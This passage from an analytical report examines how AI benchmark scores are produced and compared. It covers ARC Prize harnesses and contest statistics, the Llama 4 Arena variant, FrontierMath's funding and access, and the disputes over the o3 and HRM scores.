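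| Reasoning effort | High | Not given in the announcement |
| Cost | $18,817 | Not given in the announcement |
| Attempts | One run at each of six effort levels | Not given in the announcement |

Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The people who set the human baseline could not run code and had no scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats results from this kind of setup, including its own trial of Astra in PRO-LONG, as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

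The effect of such software is easier to see with GPT-5.6 Sol, because several teams have tested it on the same 25 public games. The model scored 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve*, Rodionov (2026) ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with files, a shell and Python. At maximum effort, the model completed every level and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

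Rodionov allowed 1,500 actions per level, far more than ARC Prize did, which may have raised the score. Sol was also released after the public games, so its training data could have included them. That alone wouldn't explain why the same model scored so much higher in one harness than another.

Having an elaborate harness seems to matter more than its details. Rodionov compared four versions of the agent, using two older models at two levels of reasoning effort. In the simplest version, the agent described each game's rules in words. In the most demanding, it had to write a working simulation of the game and check it against everything that had happened so far. The most demanding version always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but using a better model or more reasoning often helped more than changing the version. All four versions let the agent keep files and run code, which the standard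 harness doesn't allow.

### Whether a common interface is fair

The standard harness makes models easier to compare. If every company brings its own software, a score reflects both the model and the software, and nobody can tell which made the difference. ARC Prize's harness gives each model the same information and lets it decide what to write down. Deciding what to remember is part of learning an unfamiliar game, so a test of general intelligence can reasonably leave that to the model. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under these conditions.

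The foundation also expects useful harness ideas to be built into models eventually. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique that outsiders used with GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. On this view, testers lose little by waiting for models to absorb such ideas. A model that needs outside support today is less general than one that doesn't, and test scores should reflect that.

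The standard harness is also more useful for comparing the best models, because their scores still differ under it. With the adapter, they all score within a few points of 100%.

OpenAI argues that a test that discards a model's reasoning measures the interface. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning, and they work this way in ChatGPT and Codex. The official harness tested Sol under conditions few customers would choose. The two settings also contain no advice about games, so the foundation's objection to handcrafted strategies doesn't apply.

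ARC Prize's policy is to give people and machines the same testing procedure as far as possible. But the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, while the models' reasoning was discarded after each move, leaving them only a list of moves and their own remarks. A person tested that way would probably also do badly, and we wouldn't conclude that she was bad at learning.

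Sol was free to write better notes, since the standard harness carried its whole reply forward and the prompt included this information. A model that doesn't record what it has learned has a real weakness. But the weakness is fairly specific, and two ordinary settings largely remove it in Astra's case, so it would be misleading to attribute the whole gap between 62.7% and 99.9% to missing general intelligence.

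The adapter seems closer to the conditions in which people took the test, while the standard harness seems better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. But each company designs the features that the adapter uses. A company could develop memory features that happen to suit grid games especially well, and ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning that passes from one request to the next. The adapter will stay a reasonable test of a general model only if ordinary customers keep using those features for other work.

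### Which comparisons are valid

A standard score is evidence of how well a model learns a game when it has to keep its own notes, through the same interface as its rivals. A Provider Adapter score shows how well it plays with the memory features its maker offers to developers. A score from a purpose-built system shows what a particular team can get out of the model. To compare two scores fairly, one should change a single condition at a time:

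| Comparison | What differs | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sol 7.8%, Astra 62.7% | Model | Astra is far better in the standard harness |
| Sol 13.3%, Sol 38.3% | Memory settings | The settings nearly tripled Sol's score on public games |
| Astra 62.7%, Astra 99.9% | Harness and effort level | Mostly the effect of the adapter |
| Sol 7.8%, Astra 99.9% | Model, harness and possibly effort level | The separate effects can't be told apart |
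| Opus 5 30.2%, Opus 5 99.95% | Harness, tools and almost certainly games | Neither the harness's effect nor the games' |

TNW (2026) and others published an invalid comparison of two scores, 7.8% and 99.9%, which are 92.1 points apart. Astra's standard score, 62.7%, falls between them. If we ignore the change in effort level, the better model accounts for 54.9 points of the difference and the better harness for the other 37.2.

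That isn't the only way to split the points, because the harness doesn't help every model equally. OpenAI's settings raised Sol's score by 25 points on the public games. If they raised it by the same amount on the hidden games, Sol would score about 33% there, and the harness would account for 25 of the 92 points and the model for 67. ARC Prize could measure this instead of guessing by running Sol on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter.

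## How winners are selected

When ARC Prize announced the results of its 2025 contest in early December, the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 54%, achieved by a harness that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It cost about $30 a task to run. The contest prize for the top score went to NVARC, the team from NVIDIA, which scored 24.03% at $0.20 a task (ARC Prize, 2025). Poetiq's system couldn't have won the prize because the contest ran every entry offline, which ruled out systems that call a commercial model.

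The highest-scoring entry, the best system and the prizewinner can all differ, even among entries that follow the same rules. The highest score is the result of one run. The best system is the one that would do best on average on new tasks, which nobody can observe directly. The prizewinner is the team that ranks first after the organiser excludes those that didn't meet the conditions.

### Why the top score is usually too high

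Suppose 100 teams enter programs of exactly equal ability, each of which solves 20% of tasks like these on average. Each program takes its own random set of 120 tasks. The standard error of each score is 3.65 points, so some programs will do well by luck. The best of 100 independent scores lies about 2.51 standard errors above the average, which puts the expected top score at

20 + 2.51 × 3.65 = 29.2%

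None of the programs is that good. With 10 teams the expected top score would be 25.6%, and with 1,000 it would be 31.8%.

Now suppose one of the 100 teams has a better program, with a true ability of 25%. To come first, it has to beat the luckiest of the other 99, which will happen only about one time in six.

The organiser can correct the winner's score by running the winning program once more, on 120 tasks that weren't used to choose it. Its good luck on the first test doesn't carry over, so in the first example its expected score is 20%. The correction fails if the organiser gives everybody a second test and picks a new winner from the results, because the winning score is again the highest of many noisy ones.

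### Shared tasks and similar entries

In a real contest, all the teams attempt the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. If the set contains many puzzles that suit current methods, everyone's score rises together and nobody gains an advantage. In the extreme case, all 100 programs solve the same 24 tasks and fail the same 96, so they all score 20% and none of them wins by luck.

If ρ is the correlation between any two teams' errors, the expected top score is roughly

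20 + 2.51 × 3.65 × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 this gives 26.5%, and with 0.9 it gives 22.9%. The shared part of the error remains, though. If the tasks are easy for this kind of program, every score on the leaderboard is too high, and comparing the teams won't reveal it.

Entries in ARC Prize contests are likely to be highly correlated because teams copy each other's published work. ARC Prize awarded a round of prizes for open-source ARC-AGI-3 entries after a first deadline on 30 June 2026. The programs in second and third place started from the same official template and used the same model, Gemma-4-31B.

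*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) gives the best measurement of luck in these contests. It reports 189 scored runs on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, including two to five identical runs of each of nine versions of NVARC's system. The scores of identical runs had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. This is smaller than the standard error of about 4.2 points for a score near 30%, because every run used the same tasks.

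Nguyen and Trinh calculate that, with a spread of 1.94 points, the best of five identical runs will be about 2.3 points above the average, and that two versions run once each must differ by more than about 5.4 points before anyone can tell them apart. The best of 100 runs would be nearly 5 points too high. Their strongest version of the NVARC system averaged 33.06% over five runs, with a best of 34.86%, and they report both figures. Their top result, 56.67% with a larger model, comes from a single run, and they note that it is within the normal variation of a slightly different version that scored 54.44% and 55.28%.

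### ARC Prize's procedure

ARC Prize runs its contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Since 2025, the ARC-AGI-2 contest has worked as follows:

1. A team uploads a program, which Kaggle runs without internet access. The limit is 12 hours on four L4 graphics processors, for 240 hidden tasks.
2. The live board shows the program's score on the 120 semi-private tasks. Its score on the 120 fully private tasks stays hidden.
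3. After the deadline, a team that wants a prize must publish its code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. It has to do this before it sees its private score.
4. ARC Prize releases the private scores once and ranks the eligible teams by them.

The compute limit affects what the contest measures. In ARC Prize's own test, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on the semi-private tasks with no time limit. When Nguyen and Trinh first ran it under contest conditions, it scored 26.81%. Letting it reason longer about each puzzle lowered the score to 18.89%, because time ran out before it had answered many of them. They eventually reached 44.03%, mostly by changing how the program used its 12 hours. A high rank therefore reflects skill at allocating computation as well as solving puzzles. ARC Prize presumably wants this, since it regards efficiency as part of intelligence.

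Using different tasks for the live and final leaderboards helps prevent teams from gradually learning the final answers from their scores. If a team resubmits a program with one answer changed and the score rises, the team knows the new answer is right. Each score reveals very little, but the information adds up over thousands of submissions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed that developers can overfit to a hidden test in this way, as *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) explains in its discussion of how to run contests. By the end of 2024, roughly 10,000 submissions had been scored on ARC-AGI-1's 100 private tasks, and ARC Prize acknowledged the risk. The next year, it moved the live leaderboard to the semi-private set.

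Releasing private scores only once also makes it harder for a team to reach the prize threshold by luck. In 2025, a team needed 85% to unlock the $700,000 Grand Prize. Suppose a program averages 82% on the private tasks, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. It would reach 85% in about 7% of runs, so a team that could see each score and try again would have about a 75% chance of reaching the threshold within 20 tries.

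The written scoring rule doesn't quite match the scores that teams receive. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) defines the score as the average over all output grids. Nguyen and Trinh examined 89 distinct scores and found that every one fitted an average over tasks, with each task worth the same whether it has one output grid or three. The two rules could rank teams with close scores differently. In 2025, fourth and fifth place were 0.14 points apart, a sixth of what one task is worth.

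### 2024: the top score was ineligible

The team MindsAI had the highest score in the 2024 contest, 55.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. According to ARC Prize (2024), it didn't publish its code, so the $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Later accounts sometimes treat the highest score as the winning one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, labels MindsAI's 55.5% the competition winner.

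The scores don't show which team had the better system, because MindsAI's lead of two tasks out of 100 could easily be luck. Prize money can also depend on such small margins. ARC Prize lists the second- and third-place teams at 40% each, perhaps after rounding, but one received $10,000 and the other $5,000.

The requirement to publish may exclude companies that prefer to keep valuable methods secret. ARC Prize conceded in 2024 that its incentives were "not quite compatible" with well-funded start-ups, and gave MindsAI as its example. The contest's top eligible score may therefore fall short of what offline programs can do. But publication lets anyone rerun the winning program, as Nguyen and Trinh did with NVARC's.

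### 2025: live scores and final scores

ARC Prize still hosts a list of high scores from the 2025 contest, without a date or the name of the item set. The list is probably a snapshot of the live leaderboard, because it omits NVARC, which later had a higher live score than anyone listed. NVIDIA gave that score as 27.64% when it announced NVARC's win. Another copy of the announcement gives 24.03%, the final score, but still calls it the public leaderboard result.

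Four teams have both a live score and a final one, which Chollet and colleagues published in their report on the contest:

| Team | Live score | Final score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | −3.6 |
| the ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% | −0.4 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | −2.8 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | −5.4 |

All four scores fell, by 3 points on average. Selection would produce such a drop. The contest had 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, or about ten per team. If a team entered the same program ten times and the scores varied as much as in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, the team's best live score would be about 3 points above its average.

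NVARC's fall seems to have another cause, however. Nguyen and Trinh ran the team's released model four times on the semi-private tasks, and it averaged 28.96%. The released model may not be exactly the version that scored 27.64%, but its average suggests that the live score wasn't lucky. The private tasks may have been harder for NVARC's method, even though ARC Prize had matched the two sets for human difficulty. Or the team may have tuned its program to the semi-private tasks through repeated submissions. A harder private set would also have lowered the other three scores, so the four falls aren't independent evidence for selection.

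NVARC was probably the best entrant as well as the winner. It led the ARChitects by 7.5 points on the private tasks and by nearly 11 points on the live board, which used different tasks. The private lead alone is only about one and a half standard errors if the two teams' results are treated as independent.

Giotto.ai is first on the archived list, with 27.08%, but isn't among the five winners, and ARC Prize's results announcement doesn't mention it. Bad luck on the private set is unlikely to explain this, because fifth place needed only 6.53%. Giotto.ai would have had to fall by more than 20 points, over four standard errors, to miss it, and no other team in the table fell by more than six. It seems more likely that the company was ineligible or withdrew. Teams must publish their code before learning their private scores, which would give a company a reason to withdraw. MindsAI had made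 that choice a year earlier, but neither ARC Prize's announcement nor its list confirms that Giotto.ai did the same.

### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private tasks, and that Tufa Labs came second. Four teams passed 85%. Across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries.

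Having so many entries makes a high top score by luck more likely, but not nearly enough to explain the result. If all 8,466 teams had entered the ARC-AGI-2 contest with a true ability of 20% and independent errors, the expected top score would have been about 34%. Chen's score is equivalent to 109.5 of the 120 tasks, with a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it is well above the 85% threshold. It is less certain that Chen's program is better than the other three that scored above 85%, since a gap of two or three points could easily be luck.

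The prizes changed along with the contest. In 2025, the Grand Prize required a score of at least 85%. For 2026, the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, ARC Prize's pre-launch rules guaranteed the Grand Prize to the top scorer, set first prize at $425,000, and offered a separate $200,000 to the first eligible entry to reach 85%. According to Faisal, the four teams above 85% shared $150,000 instead, so ARC Prize apparently revised the terms. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed because the winner of that contest, Tufa Labs, scored only 72.56%.

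A bonus for the first team past a threshold rewards speed, and could go to a weaker program that was submitted earlier. Splitting the bonus among every team past the threshold avoids that, but each team then gets less if others succeed, so it has a reason not to help them during the contest. ARC-AGI-3's mid-contest prizes work against such secrecy by paying teams to publish early.

### Prizes awarded by judges

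ARC Prize also gives awards for papers, and for these a high score counts for much less. Under ARC Prize's 2025 rules, each paper had to describe a working entry in the contest, and judges gave it 0 to 5 points on each of six criteria:

- accuracy, based on the entry's score in the contest
- universality, meaning how well the approach would work on other problems
- progress, or how much the paper raises the chance that anyone will reach 85%
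- theory, meaning how well it explains why the method works
- completeness
- novelty

The six criteria carried equal weight, so accuracy contributed at most 5 points out of 30. The first prize of $50,000 went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that solves about 8% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The prize was twice what NVARC received for the top score. NVARC's paper got an honourable mention.

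This result seems sensible for an award meant to encourage new ideas. Researchers may learn more from a system that scores 8% with an unusual method than from one that scores 24% by refining last year's winner. But the judges had to predict which ideas would matter, and competent judges could disagree. If one paper has 24 points and another has 23, one judge can reverse their order by changing their mind about novelty.

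An outsider can't check how often that might happen, because under the 2025 rules ARC Prize won't share the rubric scores. The rules also don't name the judges or describe a way to appeal. If two papers tie, the one submitted first wins. ARC Prize can also give more or fewer awards than it announced, as it did in 2025 when it added five runners-up because it thought the papers were so good. It kept this discretion in the general rules it published before the 2026 contest. Publishing the winning papers' scores, and how closely the judges agreed, would show how close the decision for first place was.

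The number of papers rose from 90 in 2025 to 708 in 2026. First prize went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, whose system keeps a complete record of what a model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code.

Google DeepMind's 2026 contest on Kaggle depends even more on judgment. Its entrants build tests of cognitive abilities instead of systems that take them, so judges cannot rank the entries with a hidden answer key. A judge could run each test on several models and on people, and check that the results are repeatable, but would still have to decide whether the test measures, for example, attention rather than reading comprehension.

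### Testing many variants and publishing one

A company can also create a selection effect on its own by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, a website now called LMArena or Arena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from their results.

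*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the site for letting some companies test unreleased models privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. To see whether this could raise a rating, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that can interpret images. The copies received different ratings, so a company could have gained points by keeping the higher one. The gap was wider between two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked strong in internal tests.

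The study also counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. If the variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

But the variants probably weren't equally good, and choosing the best one is a normal part of developing a product. The site's operators made this point in their reply, comparing the criticism to calling a basketball star's shooting record unfair because it is the best in the league. A star's record does reflect real skill, and the top variant's rating might too, but it usually also reflects some luck. If the site discards the private votes and rates the released model from new ones, it can remove that luck from the rating while keeping any real improvement.

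That remedy works only if the company releases the variant it tested. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on the site, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the site tested the version that the public could download, it ranked 32nd. Hardly any of that gap can be luck, so the experimental version was better at winning votes.

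The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. They published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results to show what voters had preferred, and changed their policies to prevent a repeat. A company that reports a private benchmark score could protect readers in a similar way by stating how many variants it tested, how it chose among them and whether customers can use the one with the published score.

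## Who runs the test and how disputes are settled

A company that tests its own model chooses the version, the harness and the number of attempts, then decides which results to publish. It may do this honestly, but readers have little evidence beyond its own account. They can check more if an outsider runs the test, and still more if the outsider uses items the company has never seen.

### Self-reported, independent and verified scores

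| | Self-reported | Independently run | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Its developer | An outside tester | The benchmark's organiser |
| Which items | Any that the developer has | Often public ones | Hidden ones |
| What outsiders can check | Whatever the developer publishes | The method, and often the logs | The method, and the logs for public items |
| What they must trust | Nearly everything | That the model hadn't seen the items | That the hidden items didn't leak |

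OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra contains dozens of self-reported scores. OpenAI explains in the notes that each score is the best result at any level of reasoning effort. It also ran its models in a research environment or through its developer interface, which can behave slightly differently from ChatGPT.

Sometimes a developer runs the test and an outside group grades the answers. In 2025, OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers. Readers still had to trust OpenAI's account of the runs, though not its grading.

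Outside testers also make mistakes, often because their connection to the model is unreliable. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on the lower tiers of FrontierMath, 10 of the 290 problems never produced an answer despite at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. The model's score of 38% could be about 3 points too low as a result. Grok 4's run had errors on 8 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, and it scored 2%. If it had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. Epoch AI publishes these counts, so readers can work out the range of possible scores.

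A developer that runs the test itself is less likely to lose answers and knows which settings suit its model, so a self-reported score that is higher than an independent one isn't proof of dishonesty.

### ARC Prize's safeguards and their limits

ARC Prize introduced its programme of verified scores in November 2025, saying that self-reported figures came from different data and prompts and so couldn't be compared. In the same announcement, it welcomed five AI labs as donors. It therefore takes money from the kind of company it tests, and several of its rules are meant to keep that money from affecting the results.

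The ARC Prize Foundation names its donors publicly and says that none of them can access hidden items, influence its methods or delay publication. Staff and board members must disclose any shares in a lab and any advisory roles or past or pending jobs there. Anyone with such an interest takes no part in decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results.

These rules guard against favours to one donor. They do less about the foundation's incentive to stay on good terms with all the labs, which it relies on for donations, computing credits and data agreements.

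The foundation must publish a result within 30 days of the model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. This limits how long it can hold back an embarrassing result. But if a company tests a model privately, dislikes the score and never releases the model, the foundation never has to publish the result.

An academic panel reviews the policy and the methods. It had four members at the start and now has three: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. The panel doesn't review every result, so it is more likely to notice a flaw in the policy or methods than an error in an individual test run.

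ARC Prize can inspect outside teams' systems much more closely than commercial models. A team that wants a verified score must publish its full solution. The foundation reads the code to check that it follows the rules, doesn't log sensitive information and doesn't contact unknown services. It then swaps in the hidden tasks and runs the program itself. With a commercial model, it can only send questions and read the replies.

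If the foundation suspects manipulation, it investigates, and the board recommends a penalty after consulting the panel. The foundation can remove the result, publicly declare it invalid, and impose a ban, which can be permanent. The investigation is weak because the most useful evidence, such as training data and server logs, belongs to the company under suspicion. Barring a leading lab would also hurt the foundation, because people use its leaderboard to compare the leading models.

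ARC Prize also chooses which models to test, can change its criteria at any time and can take old models off the list. It gives sensible reasons, including cost and the need to limit how often hidden tasks leave its control. But when a model is missing, readers often can't tell whether ARC Prize lacked money, disagreed with the company over terms or wasn't interested. It already promises to explain why it leaves out a particular reasoning level, and could do the same for whole models.

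A company can pay for a test and still get an unflattering result. xAI paid Epoch AI to run Grok 4 on FrontierMath and supplied computing credits, and Epoch AI published the 2% score. Epoch AI had signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over publication. Those terms probably matter more than the payment, and they were quite different from the terms of its earlier agreement with OpenAI.

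### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems. It had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems not to put them in emails or shared online editors. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score of 25%, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. OpenAI's involvement had not been public until then.

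In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors to the benchmark hadn't known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that not telling them had been a mistake. He acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and said it had verbally agreed not to train on them.

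Shortly afterwards, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role. It requested this before the November announcement and received it just before the December one.

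The two explanations don't quite match. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money, but according to the later statement, Epoch AI had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Both can be true if Epoch AI could say "an AI company" but not "OpenAI". The contract would then explain why contributors didn't know the name, but not why many of them didn't know that a company was involved.

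Contributors cared about OpenAI's sponsorship for different reasons. Some might have refused to take part in work that could make AI more capable. One mathematician wrote in a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that they had guessed from the beginning that OpenAI was the sponsor, and had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but decided not to send it.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started, and to disclose both publicly. It also prepared a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own and see the problem statements. A company with the statements could pay specialists to solve them.

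The later Tier 4 partly meets the objection. In its report on GPT-5.4, Epoch AI stated that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, and that Epoch AI held out the rest. In the lower tiers, OpenAI had all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237. These counts predate version 2, but Epoch AI discloses in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

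### What access proves

OpenAI's access to the problems means it could have trained on them, but doesn't show that it did. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought at the time that the 25% score was genuine, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. OpenAI also had a reason not to train on the answers, because doing so would have ruined a test it had paid for and could use to measure its own progress.

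Epoch AI can look for signs of training by comparing a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on the others:

| Model and tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

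The GPT-5 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A model that had memorised answers should do better in the middle column, but in Tier 4 all three models did better on the held-out problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there is no evidence of overfitting. In the lower tiers, the score in the middle column is 10 points higher than on the held-out problems, but that gap is only about 1.3 standard errors.

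The comparison is weaker than it looks because the held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier for models. If the two groups were equally hard, a gap as wide as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Suppose that without any access the model would have solved 8% of the problems OpenAI has and 50% of the others. Access could then have raised its score on the problems OpenAI has from 8% to 18%, and the table would show the same results.

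Models from other companies would provide a control. If Claude and Gemini also scored much higher on the held-out problems than on the rest, the difference would reflect difficulty. If the gap was much wider for them than for OpenAI's models, OpenAI's access might have helped its models. Epoch AI has the results needed for this comparison, but with 20 held-out problems it could detect only a large effect.

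OpenAI could also have benefited from FrontierMath without training on its problems. Researchers try many changes to a model and need a hard test to tell which ones work. The LessWrong critics argued that a company that can run FrontierMath whenever it likes has an advantage over one that gets a score only after release. OpenAI could, for instance, have used the problems to check a second model that judges individual steps of reasoning. One commenter doubted that this access was worth much, because OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems. Another estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which OpenAI could easily afford.

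If OpenAI did use the problems this way, the held-out comparison probably wouldn't reveal it. Research guided by a good mathematics test should make a model better at mathematics generally, which would raise its score on both groups of problems. The score might then be a fair measure of ability, but competition between companies would be less fair, and contributors who didn't want to speed up AI development would still have reason to object.

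### Whether o3 really scored 25% on FrontierMath

Disputes about a result are usually over whether the system got the score, under what conditions, or what the score means. The argument over o3 and FrontierMath began with doubts about the score itself.

OpenAI had run the test on problems it owned, and nobody outside the company had repeated it. Meyer (2025) reports in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation "manipulative and disgraceful". Marcus wanted OpenAI to explain its arrangement with Epoch AI and say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. OpenAI hadn't answered Meyer's question about training when the article appeared.

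Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, presented the gap between this score and OpenAI's as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. Epoch AI offered three explanations for such gaps that don't require OpenAI's claim to be false. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model reason for longer, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290.

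The change of problems can't easily explain the whole difference in scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all 180 and o3 had failed all 110 additions, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%.

OpenAI also confirmed that the o3 it released in April was a different model from the one it had shown in December, and that users would get less computation. Glazer pointed out that the December announcement had included two scores for o3, one of at least 25% and one of 10% or less. Epoch AI's result is close to the lower score, which suggests that OpenAI's higher score was real but came from conditions that customers couldn't reproduce.

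Nobody has confirmed or refuted the 25% score, because OpenAI never released the system that achieved it. Epoch AI's test measured only how well the public model did with Epoch AI's harness.

### How o3-preview got its ARC-AGI-1 score

The same December model, which ARC Prize calls o3-preview, was also tested on ARC-AGI-1, this time by the organiser on its semi-private tasks, so there was much less doubt about the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7% with 6 attempts at each task and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times as much computation.

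Critics questioned the test conditions because OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. The rules allow this, but it makes the score harder to compare with those of models that had no such preparation. ARC Prize disclosed the training and noted that it hadn't tested a version without it, so readers couldn't tell how much of the score came from practice on ARC puzzles.

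The cost was also uncertain, because OpenAI wasn't selling the model and ARC Prize had to borrow the price of another one. When the results came out, it put the cheaper run on the 400 public tasks at $6,677, as Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded. That works out at about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro in March 2025 and to that of o3-pro in December 2025. Applied to the two semi-private runs, the three prices give very different bills:

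| Assumed price per million tokens | Cost of the 75.7% run | Cost of the 87.5% run |
|---|---|---|
| About $60 (December 2024) | $2,010 | $342,000 |
| About $600 (March 2025) | $20,100 | $3.4 million |
| $80 (December 2025) | $2,680 | $456,000 |

At the March price, the same 75.7% run would have cost twice the leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit. ARC Prize dated both revisions so readers can follow them, but it seems to have missed one figure. Its table still lists $66,772 for the cheaper run on the public tasks, which fits the March price. At $80 per million tokens, that run would cost about $8,900.

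ARC Prize tested the released o3 in April 2025. The model scored 41% with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI had supplied credits for some of this testing, but ARC Prize still published scores far below those it had helped OpenAI announce the previous December.

The retest doesn't show how much the ARC training had helped. OpenAI had also changed the underlying model, added the ability to interpret images, reduced the computation and adapted the model for chat. Any of these changes could have contributed to the drop, as could the decision to stop training directly on ARC tasks. To isolate the effect of the training, ARC Prize would have needed two versions of o3-preview that differed only in whether they had been trained on ARC tasks.

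In ARC Prize's runs with high reasoning effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 semi-private tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30%, if it had failed all the other tasks, to 93%, if it had solved them all. The tasks it finished first tended to be the easier ones, so 82% was probably too high an estimate for the full set. ARC Prize disclosed the 82% figure but left it off the leaderboard.

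### What the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score meant

In June 2025, the Singapore research lab Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters, far fewer than leading language models. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 and credited its brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module works with a fast module that handles details. Posts about the model on X drew over 4 million views.

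ARC Prize ran HRM on its semi-private tasks, and it scored 32%. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes the 9-point drop as on the high side of normal, given that nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. ARC Prize would have expected a badly overfitted system to fall to 10% or less. The standard error of the gap is about 5 points, so chance may account for some of it. HRM scored only 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

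So the performance was mostly real. To find out whether the brain-inspired design was responsible, a researcher named Konstantin Schürholt ran a series of ablations. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system, keeps the rest and measures the score again. These tests used the public tasks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with a standard network of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
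| Let the system revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight rounds of work instead of one | Score doubles |
| Leave out 560 additional training tasks | 31% instead of 41% |
| Train on 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

The planning and detail modules made little difference. Most of the benefit came from a loop around them that feeds the system's answer back in for improvement. Sapient had written much less about this loop in its paper. Practising this revision during training mattered more than doing it during the test. A system trained with many rounds of revision scored over 15 points higher even when it had to answer in one round.

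The ablation with fewer training tasks changes how the score should be interpreted. HRM trained on the worked examples, but not the answers, from the same 400 puzzles it was later tested on. With only those examples, it still reached 31%, so it had mostly learned each puzzle separately. It can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training, so its score doesn't show that it can look at a new puzzle and work out the rule.

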